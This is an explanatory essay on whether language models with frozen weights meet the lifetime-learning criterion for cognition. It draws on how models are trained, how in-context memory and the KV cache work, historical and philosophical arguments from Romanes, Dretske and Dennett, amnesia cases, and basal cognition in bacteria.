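# Do neural networks with frozen weights meet the lifetime-learning criterion for cognition?

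## What are frozen weights, and what does the lifetime-learning criterion ask?

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that acquire their abilities from data instead of from rules that a programmer writes down. The best known today are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers, called weights. A developer usually then stops training and runs the network with its weights fixed, or frozen. Many biologists and philosophers who study simple minds expect a cognitive system (roughly, one that takes in information about its surroundings, stores it and acts on it) to learn from what happens to it during its life. A network with frozen weights learned a great deal during training, but whether it still learns in the sense these writers mean is disputed. The answer depends on exactly what stays fixed and what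 the writers require.

### Weights, activations and state

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, and every connection has a weight. Each unit receives numbers from other units, multiplies each number by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. For example, a unit might have two incoming connections, with weights of 0.5 and −1, and output the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Inputs of 3 and 1 give an activation of 0.5, while inputs of 1 and 3 give 0, so the activation can change while the weights stay the same. If the weight of −1 is changed to 1, the original inputs of 3 and 1 give 2.5 instead of 0.5. Large language models do this arithmetic with billions of weights, in some cases more than a trillion.

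Many networks also carry something over from one step to the next. The state of a running system is everything inside it that past inputs can alter while the weights stay the same. With that term in hand, two lines describe the whole arrangement:

output = *f*(input, state; weights)

new state = *g*(input, state; weights)

Training changes the weights. Once the weights are frozen, use of the network can change only the state.

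### How a language model gets its weights

Every language model starts out with random weights. In pretraining, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe it, developers run a huge body of text through the network, often trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and have it predict each token from the ones before. The aim is to find weights Θ that make the following sum as large as possible:

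Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here uᵢ is the token at position *i* and *k* is the number of earlier tokens that the network can use. In practice, the training program takes a batch of text, calculates which direction to move each weight to make the correct tokens more probable, moves each weight slightly in that direction, and repeats with the next batch. Training a large commercial model can take months.

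The resulting network can continue a text, but it makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further on examples, typically instructions paired with good responses. They then train it by reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses, a separate model learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further changes to the weights. In mathematics and programming, a checking program can supply the reward instead, for instance +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Both stages alter the same weights that hold what the network learned in pretraining. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, lists as a misconception the idea that these stages add a filter to a finished network.

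Once training ends and the network is deployed, it computes outputs from inputs, which engineers call inference, and its weights no longer change. Developers stop training for practical reasons, not mathematical ones, and *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes one of them. Between its release and its retirement, a model collects benchmark reports, safety reviews, integration tests and perhaps an outside body's approval, all of which refer to one exact set of weights. If the weights change, those records no longer describe the model in use. Freezing applies only to a particular version, though. A company may keep logs of conversations and use them to train a successor, so what a user typed in March can affect weights that somebody else uses the following year.

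### What changes during a conversation

The context window is the text or other input that a language model can use when producing its next output. It includes the user's messages, the model's own replies, and any documents or instructions the surrounding software adds. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, likens it to a "working memory" and gives a maximum of a million tokens for the larger models. The network itself is a function from a text to a next token and keeps nothing between calls. Chat software provides continuity by resending the whole conversation with each new message.

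Most language models are transformers, networks in which each layer turns every token into three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the newest token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, then mixes their values in proportions set by that comparison. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same when new tokens arrive, so the software can store them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them each time. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) splits the work into two phases. In prefilling, the system processes the text it has received and fills the cache. In decoding, it produces the reply one token at a time, adding each new token's keys and values to the cache and using all the older ones. The cache only saves computation. If it were deleted, running the same text through the same weights would recreate it, apart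 from rounding differences.

*The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) gives figures for Llama-3-70B, an older model that Meta released openly. Its weights occupy 140 gigabytes, and each token of text adds 327,680 bytes to the cache. Suppose a user mentions to this model, in a message of 20 tokens, that her sister has moved from Leeds to Turin. The cache grows by about 6.6 megabytes. A few minutes later she asks which airport to fly to for a visit to her sister, and the model names Turin's, which it could only have guessed without the earlier message. The model's behaviour now depends on something that happened in the conversation, although its weights have not changed. If she asks again in a new conversation, the model no longer has the information about Turin. That information was also never available in any other conversations running on the same weights at the time, because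 each conversation has its own cache. A running copy of a model, with its own state and history, is called an instance.

Some models store the past this way in only some of their layers. Qwen3.6-27B, a newer model that *Minima-KV* (2026) uses as its example, has a growing cache in just 16 of its 64 layers, so it adds only 65,536 bytes per token. The other 48 layers have a recurrent state, a fixed-size block of numbers that the system updates as it processes the text and that keeps only a running summary of what came before.

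Many products also store information outside the network. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* gives an example in which someone states a preference on a Tuesday, Claude writes it in a note, and on Thursday the software adds the note to the context of a new conversation before the first message. Lin distinguishes parametric memory (in the weights), contextual memory (in the current input) and external memory (in logs, profiles and databases), and attributes much of the confusion about what chatbots remember to conflating the three. Engineers often call language models stateless, which according to Lin means only that the weights are fixed during use.

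A model can draw on the same fact from its weights or from its context. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares the two. The experimenters train a pretrained model on 20 facts, one after another, then question it without repeating the facts, so any benefit must come from the altered weights. They also question the original model, with its weights unchanged, and include the relevant fact in the prompt. A correct answer looks the same in both cases, but the two methods differ in where the fact is held and how long it stays there.

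### The criterion and the conflict

The lifetime-learning criterion requires a cognitive system to change its behaviour as a result of its own experience. The naturalist George Romanes made learning from individual experience his test of mind in *Animal intelligence* (1882). More recently, *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (2026) proposed four criteria that jointly mark the lower limit of cognition in living things, one of which is that past interactions with the environment modify the system's structure or behaviour.

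The criterion is awkward to apply to a language model because it is not obvious what counts as the model's life, or when that life starts. The network learned nearly everything it can do from data, so its abilities were hardly wired in by hand. But it learned them before release, and its weights no longer change, whatever happens in use. A rough parallel is a dog that learned all its tricks as a puppy and has been unable to learn since, though nobody doubts that the puppy and the dog are one animal with one life.

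### Learning, memory, adaptation and evolution

Learning has no agreed definition. Lövdén, Hansson and Voits (2026), in *Learning*, cite a count of more than 50 definitions across psychology, neuroscience, behavioural ecology and computer science, and propose another meant to cover organisms, machines and groups. They say a system learns when processing information from its environment changes its properties so that it could now behave differently and would react differently to the same information. For example, if hearing that Paris is the capital of France changes someone, they will react differently when they hear it again. A broken leg and genetically programmed growth also change behaviour, but they don't count as learning because the change doesn't come from processing information from the environment.

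The definition combines two older approaches. Functional definitions identify learning with a change in behaviour. They work for any kind of system, but they miss whatever a creature has learned but not yet shown. Structural definitions identify learning with an internal change, such as a change in the strength of connections, which can tie learning to one kind of mechanism. Lövdén and colleagues therefore require some internal change but leave its nature unspecified. Their definition can thus apply to machines, but it does not settle whether a few megabytes of cached keys and values are a changed property of the system or part of what the system is currently processing.

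Many definitions of learning, though not theirs, also require the change to last. *Learning in Plants* (2016), which discusses conditioning in the sensitive plant *Mimosa pudica*, treats persistence as a generally agreed requirement and excludes temporary fluctuations, fatigue and development. How long the change must last is a separate question, and it matters for a system whose state may vanish when a conversation closes.

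Memory is the retention of information over time. *The cognitive cell* (Lyon, 2015), a review of bacterial behaviour, uses a permissive definition that accepts any period longer than zero. *Memory and Self* (2013) quotes a stricter one, under which the individual must have acquired the information during its own development, rather than inheriting it, and must be able to recall it later for use in behaviour. Learning requires memory, since a change that left no trace could not affect what comes next. Something can have memory without learning, however, as a camera does when it stores a picture and goes on working exactly as before.

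"Adaptation" is the ambiguous word in this group. Physiologists use it for a reversible adjustment within an individual, such as eyes growing more sensitive in the dark. This happens in much the same way every night, and most definitions of learning exclude such cases. Evolutionary biologists use it for a trait that natural selection has spread through a population. *Defining Learning*, a chapter of an open university textbook, contrasts such traits with learning through the example of birds, which do not learn to fly but may well learn a route.

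Evolution by natural selection requires that individuals differ, that offspring inherit some of the differences, and that some variants leave more offspring than others. Over generations, the make-up of the population changes, even if no individual member does, whereas learning changes the individual. *Evolutionary Connectionism* (2015) points to formal models of selection and of learning that are mathematically equivalent, so the equations alone do not always show which process they describe. To tell them apart, one has to ask whether an individual or a line of descent is changing.

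One process can also give rise to the other, as evolution did when it produced brains that learn. In engineering, this is called meta-learning: a slow outer process of training produces a system that can learn quickly. Suppose developers train a network on thousands of short games, each with its own hidden rule, and adjust the weights according to how well the network is playing by the end of each game. The network will score better if its weights let it use its early moves to improve its later ones, so training tends to produce such weights. The developers then freeze the weights. If the training has worked, the network will still improve from the first move to the last in a game it has never played, through changes in its state. Language models do something similar, called in-context learning. They perform better on a task when the prompt contains a few examples or some feedback, and researchers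 have studied extensively what the models take from them.

### Two readings and three ways out

The difficulty of meeting the criterion depends on what "learning" means, and Lyon sets out two options. On the broad reading, any change of behaviour that depends on past experience is enough. On the narrow reading, the system must be capable of conditioning (as when a dog comes to salivate at a bell that has regularly preceded food) or of changing the rules that govern its behaviour. The choice could decide whether the model counts as having learned in the conversation about Turin. What it said about airports depended on what the user had told it, as the broad reading requires. It is less clear whether a rule had changed, because one could also describe the model as applying an old rule, such as "use what the text says", to a longer text.

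The conflict might be resolved in three ways. The first is to count training as part of the network's life, so that it did learn within its lifetime, but before people began using it. The second is to set training aside and argue that changes in the network's state are learning, even though its weights stay fixed. The third is to accept that frozen weights are an obstacle and modify the system so that its weights keep changing while it is in use.

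## Why treat learning within a lifetime as a mark of mind?

These three ways out are needed only if learning matters to cognition. The idea that it does began in Victorian zoology, as a practical way to tell from the outside which animals have minds. Later writers gave learning a larger role, and some made it a requirement.

### Romanes and the limits of heredity

People know their own minds directly but have to infer other minds from behaviour. Behaviour that looks purposeful is not enough to show a mind, because it can happen without a mind guiding it. Romanes gives the example of a man whose broken back has cut the nervous connection between his brain and his legs. His feet jerk away when tickled, although he feels nothing, because the spinal cord produces the movement by itself.

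Romanes compares such a reflex to a machine worked by an operator. The same stimulus produces the same movement every time, because the animal has inherited a nervous system built to respond in that way. He argues that heredity, which is fixed before the individual's life begins, cannot have provided in advance for changes to that system during its life. If an animal makes new adjustments, or modifies old ones, according to the results of its own experience, Romanes concludes that its behavior involves more than reflex, and he considers this the best outward evidence of mind that an observer can get.

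Romanes gives the example of a hungry dog that smells meat and eats it. The whole sequence could be reflex. But if someone teaches the dog, over several lessons, to leave the meat alone until it hears a certain word, the dog cannot have inherited its response to that word, because the trainer could have picked any other. Romanes thought that this was the same kind of evidence people have for one another's minds, and that anyone who rejected it for dogs would have to reject it for humans too.

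The step about heredity is weak because an inherited tendency can also produce changes that depend on what happens to an individual. Nothing a person inherits specifies that they will take up rowing, but skin has an inherited tendency to thicken where it is rubbed, so a rower's hands grow calluses. Nobody takes calluses for a sign of mind. Romanes could answer that the rower did not *learn* the calluses, but then the word "learn" excludes them, and the argument about heredity has not explained what is special about learning. The ability to learn is itself inherited, and Romanes comes close to this point in a footnote. Newborn babies do not shut their eyes when something approaches, and they pick up the habit by experience, but he doubts that they would do so as quickly if their ancestors had not always needed to protect their eyes. His argument does establish the more modest claim that ancestry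 alone cannot explain a learned response, and that an explanation has to include what happened to the animal that learned it.

Romanes warns that the test is "not rigidly exclusive": behaviour that fails it may involve a mind, and behaviour that passes may have a non-mental element. He says he will use it only to fix "the upper limit of non-mental action", never the lower limit of mental action. An animal that learns has gone beyond what reflexes can explain, but one that does not learn may still have a mind. He thinks mind probably began to appear long before any animal was advanced enough to pass the test. Romanes, the classic source of the lifetime-learning criterion, therefore treats learning as evidence of mind but not as a requirement for it.

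Romanes's one requirement was that the behaviour come from a living organism. He inferred other minds by analogy with his own body, and he considered rivers and winds too unlike it for the analogy to work. He would presumably have rejected a computer program because it is not alive, before asking whether it learned.

### From evidence to requirement

Morgan (1900), in *Animal Behaviour*, treats profiting by experience as the "keynote of intelligent behaviour" and uses this criterion to challenge the psychologist Alfred Binet, who had described microscopic organisms as having memory, fear and choice. Morgan cites experiments by the zoologist Herbert Jennings on *Paramecium*, a single-celled creature that swims by beating tiny hairs. Paramecia gather around a clot of bacteria and feed on it, but they gather around blotting paper too and stay just as long, so their gathering around food is not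 evidence of choice. Contact with almost any solid slows the hairs and tends to stop the cell. Paramecia also collect in faintly acid water, which they enter by accident and remain in because they jerk backwards and turn whenever they reach its edge. Since the same few reactions account for all this, Morgan sees no sign that the cells have profited by experience. He leaves open whether some dim consciousness accompanies the reactions.

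The physiologist Jacques Loeb went much further. In *Comparative Physiology of the Brain and Comparative Psychology* (1900) he set out to replace words such as "consciousness" with physiological processes. He took the mark of mind to be associative memory, the mechanism by which a stimulus comes to produce its own effects and also those of other stimuli that once acted on the animal at nearly the same time. He rejected purposefulness as the mark because a moth flying into a flame obeys the same laws of orientation as a plant bending towards the light, and a developing embryo is as purposeful as any deliberate act. If an animal can be trained, it has associative memory, and Loeb thought "consciousness" was only a metaphysician's name for what associative memory produces. He concluded that wasps had associative memory and that single-celled animals, jellyfish and their relatives, and worms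 had none.

Romanes would have left open whether the worms had minds. Loeb concluded that they did not, because he had made learning part of the definition of mind and believed the worms could not learn. They have since been found to be trainable.

An early critic, the psychologist Robert Yerkes, saw two difficulties. The first, from *Animal Psychology and Criteria of the Psychic*, is that failing to train an animal proves very little. A crayfish may need a hundred or more experiences to learn something that a frog learns in twenty, a dog in perhaps five and a person in one. The physiologist Albrecht Bethe had given a crab about five chances to avoid a dangerous object and, when it did not improve, declared that crabs have no psychic processes. Yerkes asked who should decide how many chances "the poor brute" gets. He added that no experimenter had yet shown any organism to be incapable of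 learning from experience.

The second difficulty Yerkes raised is more serious because it threatens even the modest use of learning as evidence. If all living matter is modifiable, as he believed, then every living thing passes the test, and it can't separate organisms with minds from those without. Jennings had already found that *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped single-celled organism, reacts differently to a stimulus after earlier encounters with it, although the change is short-lived. Yerkes concluded that how an animal learns is more informative than whether it learns, and that different kinds of learning mark different grades of mind. He also treated learning as only one of six signs of mind, three structural and three behavioural, and urged psychologists not to rely on any single one.

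This disagreement continues in the broad and narrow readings of the criterion. Like Yerkes, some recent writers single out a particular kind of learning. In *Experiencing*, Ginsburg and Jablonka propose associative learning in animals with a highly interconnected central nervous system as a criterion, though for identifying consciousness rather than cognition.

### Dretske's argument from content

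For Romanes and Loeb, learning was something an observer could look for. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske gave it a role in explaining behaviour. Suppose a man walks to the kitchen because he wants a drink and believes there is a beer in the fridge. A neuroscientist could, in principle, account for every step by nerve impulses and muscle contractions, without mentioning beer. It is then hard to see what the content of the belief (what it is about) contributes, because the impulses would move his legs in the same way whatever they meant.

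Dretske responds by distinguishing two meanings of "why did that happen?" Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate them with a house where the garage door opens whenever the day gets warm. The heat bends a metal strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the motor. This is the triggering cause, but it doesn't explain why anyone would connect a thermostat to a garage door. Perhaps the owner wants to cool the house, let the dog out in warm weather, or play a joke. That kind of explanation gives the structuring cause, the reason the system is built so that this trigger has this effect. In Dretske's own later example, from *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

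He then looks for a case in which the content of an inner state is a structuring cause and no engineer has done the wiring. He finds one in operant conditioning, the kind of learning in which rewards and punishments shape what an animal does. For example, a rat may be in a box with a light and a lever, where pressing the lever brings food only if the light is on.

1. Before any training, some state of the rat's brain, C, occurs when the light is on. C *indicates* the light, in the sense in which a wide tree ring indicates a year of strong growth: where there is one, there tends to be the other. Indication in this sense is very common, and a single state can indicate many things at once.
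2. At first C has no effect on lever-pressing. Sooner or later the rat happens to press the lever while the light is on, and gets food. As this is repeated, C gradually comes to cause the pressing movement, M.
3. The food depended on the light. If it had not, C would not have gained control of M. So the fact that C indicates the light is part of the reason why C now causes M.
4. C has thereby acquired the function of indicating the light, much as the strip in a thermostat has the function of indicating temperature. Once it has that function it can also fail at it, for instance by occurring in the dark, and so C now *represents* the light, rightly or wrongly.

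The electrical properties of C still trigger the movement. But what C indicates explains why C now produces M in this rat rather than some other movement, so C's content does explain something. Dretske calls the result a belief, or at least a proto-belief. Unlike the thermostat's strip, which got its function from a designer's intentions, C got its function from what happened to this rat.

Lockery and Stich compared Dretske's account with what neuroscientists knew at the time. Researchers had found many brain states that vary with particular stimuli, which could serve as C, and regions where artificial stimulation produces particular movements, which could serve as M. Little was known about how operant conditioning connects C to M, so they turned to classical (Pavlovian) conditioning and found that the account fitted its known mechanisms well. They also concluded that the account fails to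 capture necessary features of human mental representation. That objection is serious if the aim is to explain Fred's belief about the beer, but less serious here, because a criterion for minimal cognition has to work for rats and simpler animals and can leave the rest of human thought to a richer theory.

### Why not instincts?

Natural selection can also give an inner state control of a movement because of what the state indicates. Ganson's *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* describes predators that live among brightly coloured poison frogs. A predator can't learn to avoid the frogs by trial and error if the first one it eats kills it, so the aversion has to be inborn. Ancestors in which the sight of bright colours caused avoidance survived to breed because bright colours went with poison. The four steps therefore still seem to hold when selection replaces food rewards.

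Dretske denied that meaning contributes to innate behaviour. Suppose that predators with an innate aversion to bright, poisonous frogs become cut off in a region where the only bright frogs are harmless mimics. Bright colours there no longer indicate poison, but the predators go on avoiding bright frogs exactly as before. Since the behaviour continues without the meaning, Dretske inferred that the meaning was not contributing to it. By contrast, a bird that has learned from a few stings to avoid striped insects will usually lose the aversion after repeated experience of harmless striped insects. Dretske wrote that only in learned behaviour of this kind is information itself "put to work in the production and control of behavior".

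Dretske had another reason, which concerns what selection explains. The philosopher Elliott Sober imagined a classroom that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room can read, but not why Sam can, since he could read before he applied. Dretske argued that selection likewise explains why the surviving predators all avoid bright frogs, but not why a particular predator's brain connects colour with avoidance. That predator's genes and development explain the connection, and what the colour means plays no part in them. When an animal learns the connection, however, what the colour means helps to explain why that animal's brain is wired as it is.

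Several philosophers reject the restriction to learning. Ruth Millikan, in *Explanation in Biopsychology*, holds that psychological categories are defined by function in the biologist's sense, in which a thing's function depends on its evolutionary history rather than its current dispositions. A diseased heart still has the function of pumping because pumping by earlier hearts helped their owners survive and reproduce. On this view, inborn states can also have content, so a frog that snaps at a lead pellet has mistaken it for food even if it never learned to snap. Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), includes both learning from feedback and natural selection among the processes that can ground content. If either is right, an animal could have states about its surroundings without having learned anything.

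Ganson responds directly to the case of the isolated predators. He grants that the information in the colour does not produce the movement, but argues that it explains whether the movement succeeds. Suppose a predator refuses 100 bright frogs, of which 90 are poisonous, so 90 refusals were worthwhile. Mimics then move in, and only 30 of the next 100 bright frogs are poisonous. The predator's eyes, brain and behaviour have not changed, but successful refusals have dropped from 90 to 30 because the colour has become a worse guide to poison. Since the information can change while the causal chain from eye to muscle stays the same, the two play separate roles, and the information helps explain success even when the response is fixed.

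This is a good reply to the claim that information plays no explanatory role in instincts, but it works by changing what has to be explained, as Ganson acknowledges. Dretske could accept that information explains why an instinct succeeds and still maintain that that information does not govern what the individual does.

Ganson notes in passing that a learned response, once it has become a habit, often continues with no further reward. This is a more serious problem for Dretske's position, because such a habit is as insensitive to changed circumstances as an instinct is. If content matters only while behaviour can still respond to feedback, settled habits are excluded along with instincts. If it is enough that feedback once set up the connection behind the behaviour, habits qualify, but selection likewise set up the connections behind instincts. The only remaining difference is Sober's point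 that learning explains facts about the individual and selection only facts about the population. Dretske's case for requiring learning then depends on that point and on the assumption that cognition has to be explained one individual at a time. A network with frozen weights is something like a habit, because feedback shaped its responses earlier but no longer does.

### Dennett's ladder

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) and *Kinds of Minds* (1996), Daniel Dennett places learning within a ranking of four types of creature, which differ in where trial and error takes place.

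Darwinian creatures have fixed responses. Some are born inclined to eat a poisonous berry and others to avoid it. Those that eat it die, so the next generation avoids it, although no individual has improved. Skinnerian creatures, named after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, can try different actions and repeat the ones that bring rewards. One that eats the berry and gets sick avoids that kind of berry afterwards. If it survives the first berry, it learns in a day what natural selection would take generations to produce.

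Popperian creatures avoid some of that risk by first testing an action in an inner model of their surroundings. They are named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that this allows our hypotheses to die in our stead. A Popperian creature might see a sick bird under the bush and never taste the berry. Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also use tools that others have made, above all words. They can read a warning sign and so benefit from the mistakes of people they have never met.

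The ladder explains why learning is worth having, since learning is the first rung on which an individual, and not just its lineage, gets better at living. This does not imply that minds begin with learning, and Dennett does not claim that they do. He is willing to describe even a thermostat as having very simple beliefs when doing so helps predict what it will do, so he does not need a rung that divides minds from everything else.

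A system can also have a higher rung's ability without a lower one's. A traditional chess program tries out thousands of moves on an internal board and discards the bad ones before it plays, which is the Popperian ability. Yet it can start every game in the same state, having retained nothing from its losses. Its programmers supplied the inner model that an animal would have had to inherit or learn. Whether such a program has any cognition is disputed, but its place on the ladder is not a good enough reason to deny it, since the program has the higher ability and lacks the lower one.

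### Amnesia as a test of the requirement

People who lose the ability to form new memories ought to be a good test of whether thinking requires learning, because no one doubts that they think. The best-studied case is Henry Molaison, known in the scientific literature as H.M. until his death in 2008. In 1953, when he was 27, the surgeon William Scoville removed tissue from both sides of his brain, including much of the hippocampus, to treat severe epilepsy. The seizures became less frequent, but Molaison had profound anterograde amnesia, an inability to form lasting new memories. He could talk with someone he had just met and fail to recognise them a few minutes later. His intelligence was unimpaired, and he still spoke well and remembered much of his earlier life. He could also remember something new for as long as he kept attending to it. The psychologist Brenda Milner reported that he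 once kept the number 584 in mind for about a quarter of an hour by working out a scheme for remembering it. A minute or so after he stopped, he had forgotten the number and the scheme.

Molaison could still learn in some ways. Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror, which most people find very awkward at first. Over three days he made fewer and fewer errors, although each day he had no memory of doing the task before. Later experimenters repeatedly sounded a tone just before blowing a puff of air at his eye, and he came to blink at the tone. He learned this more slowly than a healthy man of similar age, but it is a standard case of conditioning.

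Molaison therefore meets Romanes's criterion, because he changed his behaviour as a result of his own experience. He meets even the narrow reading, because he was capable of conditioning, so he is not a counterexample. But his case does show that the criterion should not be tightened to require storing new facts and events for later recall. That ability cannot be necessary for cognition, because Molaison barely had it and still spent more than fifty years reasoning, joking and solving crosswords.

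A defender of the criterion can add that Molaison had learned normally for 27 years, and that his later thinking relied on what he had learned. That seems right, but a defender who says this concedes that the criterion requires only past learning, not ongoing learning.

A cleaner test would be a person who had stopped learning entirely. A reader put a similar case to the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who argues that language models are not conscious because they do not learn continually. The reader asked whether a person would lack consciousness if Alzheimer's disease or intoxication left them learning less than a language model does within its context window. In his published reply, Hoel does not accept that in-context learning is real learning, since no weights change, and he suggests that substituting inputs and outputs could mimic it. He also thinks people underestimate what a complete loss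 of learning would involve. In his view, all memory is plasticity, some of which lasts longer than the rest, so a person with no plasticity would experience every moment without any context. He adds that the brain might lose control of the organs before reaching that point.

Hoel words the last suggestion as speculation, but his point about context is stronger. Someone who retained nothing could not understand a sentence, because they would have forgotten the beginning by the time they reached the end. Thought therefore does seem to require some retention. But this retention lasts only seconds, and Hoel can count it as learning only by using the word very broadly. His other point then becomes harder to defend, because if a person learns by holding the first half of a sentence in mind, a language model that uses the first half of a conversation to answer the second half seems to be doing something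 comparable. Hoel would reply that the brain changes physically and the weights do not. However, neuroscientists disagree about how much short-term memory depends on brief changes in the connections between neurons and how much it depends on neurons that keep firing, which is closer to a network's state than to its weights.

### Evidence or requirement?

Learning is still evidence of a mind despite these objections, but in a more limited way. If an animal acts on an arbitrary signal that it first met last week, its ancestry cannot explain the response, and some part of the animal must be carrying information from its own past. As Yerkes said, the strength of this evidence depends on the kind of learning. A dog that has learned to wait for a word is much stronger evidence than a brief change in a *Stentor*, which is weak evidence. None of this shows that a creature that does not learn lacks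 a mind.

Making learning a requirement takes a further premise, and Loeb's was a definition. Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, instead argues that agency requires control and that systems acquire control by learning. The second premise is open to doubt, since a newly hatched turtle crawls to the sea without practice. Räz could say that the hatchling is not yet an agent, but the thesis would then be about agency in a demanding sense, and a creature might lack that kind of agency and still take in information, store it and act on it.

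Dretske's argument is the best of those for requiring learning. It shows how learning alone could connect meaning to movement in a way that the individual's own history explains. The argument succeeds only if Millikan and Shea are wrong that selection can play the same role, and that dispute is unresolved. Even if it succeeds, it most clearly requires that learning has already set up the connections behind present behaviour. For example, a rat that could learn nothing more after its last training session would still press the lever because of what the light had meant.

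## How much learning do accounts of basal cognition require?

Dretske started from human belief and looked for simpler animals that might share it, whereas researchers in basal cognition start with simple organisms. They study capacities such as perception, memory and decision making in bacteria, slime moulds, plants and animals with very simple nervous systems, and then ask which principles carry over to more complex creatures. Lyon and Cheng (2023), in *Basal cognition*, stress that the name refers to this method and not to a special kind of cognition. The work matters for machines because a standard that a bacterium can meet does not require a brain. However, the field has no agreed standard, and several of its best-known accounts list learning as a part of cognition without requiring it.

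### Lyon's definition and toolkit

The comparative psychologist Sara Shettleworth defines cognition as the mechanisms that let animals take in information about their surroundings, process it, store it and act on it. She gives perception, learning, memory and decision making as examples. Lyon applies this definition to microbes and adds that an organism uses these mechanisms for "becoming familiar with, valuing," and interacting with its environment so that it can survive, grow and reproduce. Lyon's version does not include the word "learning". "Becoming familiar with" comes closest, but it could mean keeping something from earlier encounters or merely detecting what is there now.

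Lyon then lists eight capacities that well-studied bacteria such as *Escherichia coli* appear to have: sensing, valence (assigning a positive or negative value to current conditions), behaviour, memory, learning, anticipation, the integration of signals from several sources (which Lyon equates with decision making), and communication. Learning here means adapting behaviour to past experience in a way that speeds up the response.

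Lyon's "toolkit" is an inventory of what these bacteria can do, which doesn't imply that an organism with only seven of the eight capacities lacks cognition. Lyon later wrote *Reframing cognition* (2021) with the philosopher Fred Keijzer and the biologists Detlev Arendt and Michael Levin. They also include learning in a toolkit, and they say that scientists can study each capacity relatively independently of the others. That is a sensible way to organise research, but it doesn't establish how many of the capacities an organism needs to count as cognitive.

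Lyon does argue that memory is indispensable, because an organism without it could not detect change and so could alter its behaviour only at random. This does not make learning indispensable too, since a system can have memory without learning.

Lyon and Cheng conclude that all living things engage in cognition, by both Shettleworth's definition and Lyon's, though they leave open whether other scientists will accept such a broad conception. If they are right, learning can be necessary for cognition only if every living thing learns, which nobody has shown. Lyon lists 3 known signalling systems in *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside aphids, and 459 in one strain of *E. coli*. An experiment would be needed to find out whether a cell as simple as *Buchnera* can learn, but it is cognitive by both definitions.

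### The broad and narrow readings

The two readings of "learning" come from a table in which Lyon lists a broad, biological conception and a narrow, human-based one for each of thirteen capacities. The narrow conception of learning is classical conditioning or changed rules.

The label "human" fits the learning row less well than some others. The narrow definition of communication is a system of spoken or written symbols with grammatical rules, which no one expects a rat to have. But experimenters have conditioned rats, bees and sea slugs, so a critic who holds a machine to the narrow definition of learning is not asking it to resemble a person.

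The narrow entry is also harder to apply than it looks, because whether a rule has changed depends on how one describes it. Before training, a dog salivates at food, and afterwards it salivates at food or the bell. This can be described as a change of rule, or as the dog following a single rule all along, to salivate at whatever regularly comes before food. The language model that used a remark about Turin could be redescribed in a similar way. If redescribing the rule is enough to show that the model did not learn, it also shows that the dog did not, so a critic who wants to separate the two cases needs some other difference between them.

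The broad entry has the opposite problem of counting too much as learning. Suppose a thermostat turns a heater on when the room falls below 19°C and off when it rises above 21°C. At 20°C the heater may be on or off, depending on which limit the room last crossed. The thermostat's behaviour therefore depends on its past, and if every such dependence counts as learning, thermostats learn. Lyon could reply that a thermostat has no experience, but that reply requires an account of what experience is.

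### How bacteria use the past

*E. coli* finds food by chemotaxis, movement guided by chemicals. It swims in fairly straight runs, broken by tumbles that leave it facing in a random direction, and it tumbles less often when conditions are improving. To detect an improvement, the cell must compare the present with the recent past. When an attractant, such as an amino acid, binds to the cell's receptors, the signal for tumbling quickly weakens. Enzymes also attach small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, but more slowly, and this restores the usual rate of tumbling even though the attractant is still there. Because the tags lag behind changes in the attractant's concentration, they record what it was a little earlier.

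In a simplified version, the cell responds to *c* − *m*, where *c* is the current concentration and *m* is the concentration that the tags reflect. If a cell has settled at a concentration of 10 and swims into one of 20, the difference is 10, so it tumbles less and keeps going. Once *m* has risen to 20, the difference is zero and the cell tumbles at its usual rate. If the cell arrives from a concentration of 30 instead, the difference is −10 and it tumbles more. The current concentration is 20 in all three cases, but the cell behaves differently because of the concentrations it was in earlier. Lyon reports that this memory lasts from seconds to more than five minutes, depending on the protein, and that five minutes was the longest the experimenters could observe.

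This is enough for the broad reading, but it is not conditioning, and the cell's rule of continuing while things improve stays the same throughout. The process also resembles the way eyes grow more sensitive in the dark, which most definitions of learning exclude. There is some evidence that experience also alters how the cell makes the comparison, which would be closer to learning. According to *Bacterial memory in antibiotic resistance evolution and nanotechnology in evolutionary biology*, cells that have already swum through unevenly distributed attractants adapt faster afterwards and make quicker progress.

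Lyon's review also describes a stronger candidate, involving phosphate, a nutrient that *E. coli* needs. When phosphate runs short, a sensor protein called PhoR activates a second protein, PhoB, which switches on genes that help the cell scavenge for more. Those genes include the ones for PhoR and PhoB, so a starving cell builds up a stock of the proteins it uses to respond to starvation. Hoffer and colleagues (2001) tested whether this stock would speed up the cell's response to the next shortage.

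Hoffer and colleagues kept one group of cells short of phosphate for 45 minutes and then gave them plenty for an hour, while control cells had plenty throughout. They then moved both groups to a low-phosphate medium and measured how quickly the cells began to make alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme that helps them extract phosphate from other compounds. The previously starved cells responded faster, and the faster response was associated with a build-up of the signalling proteins. The researchers considered this different from the adaptation in chemotaxis and more like the way an immune system learns.

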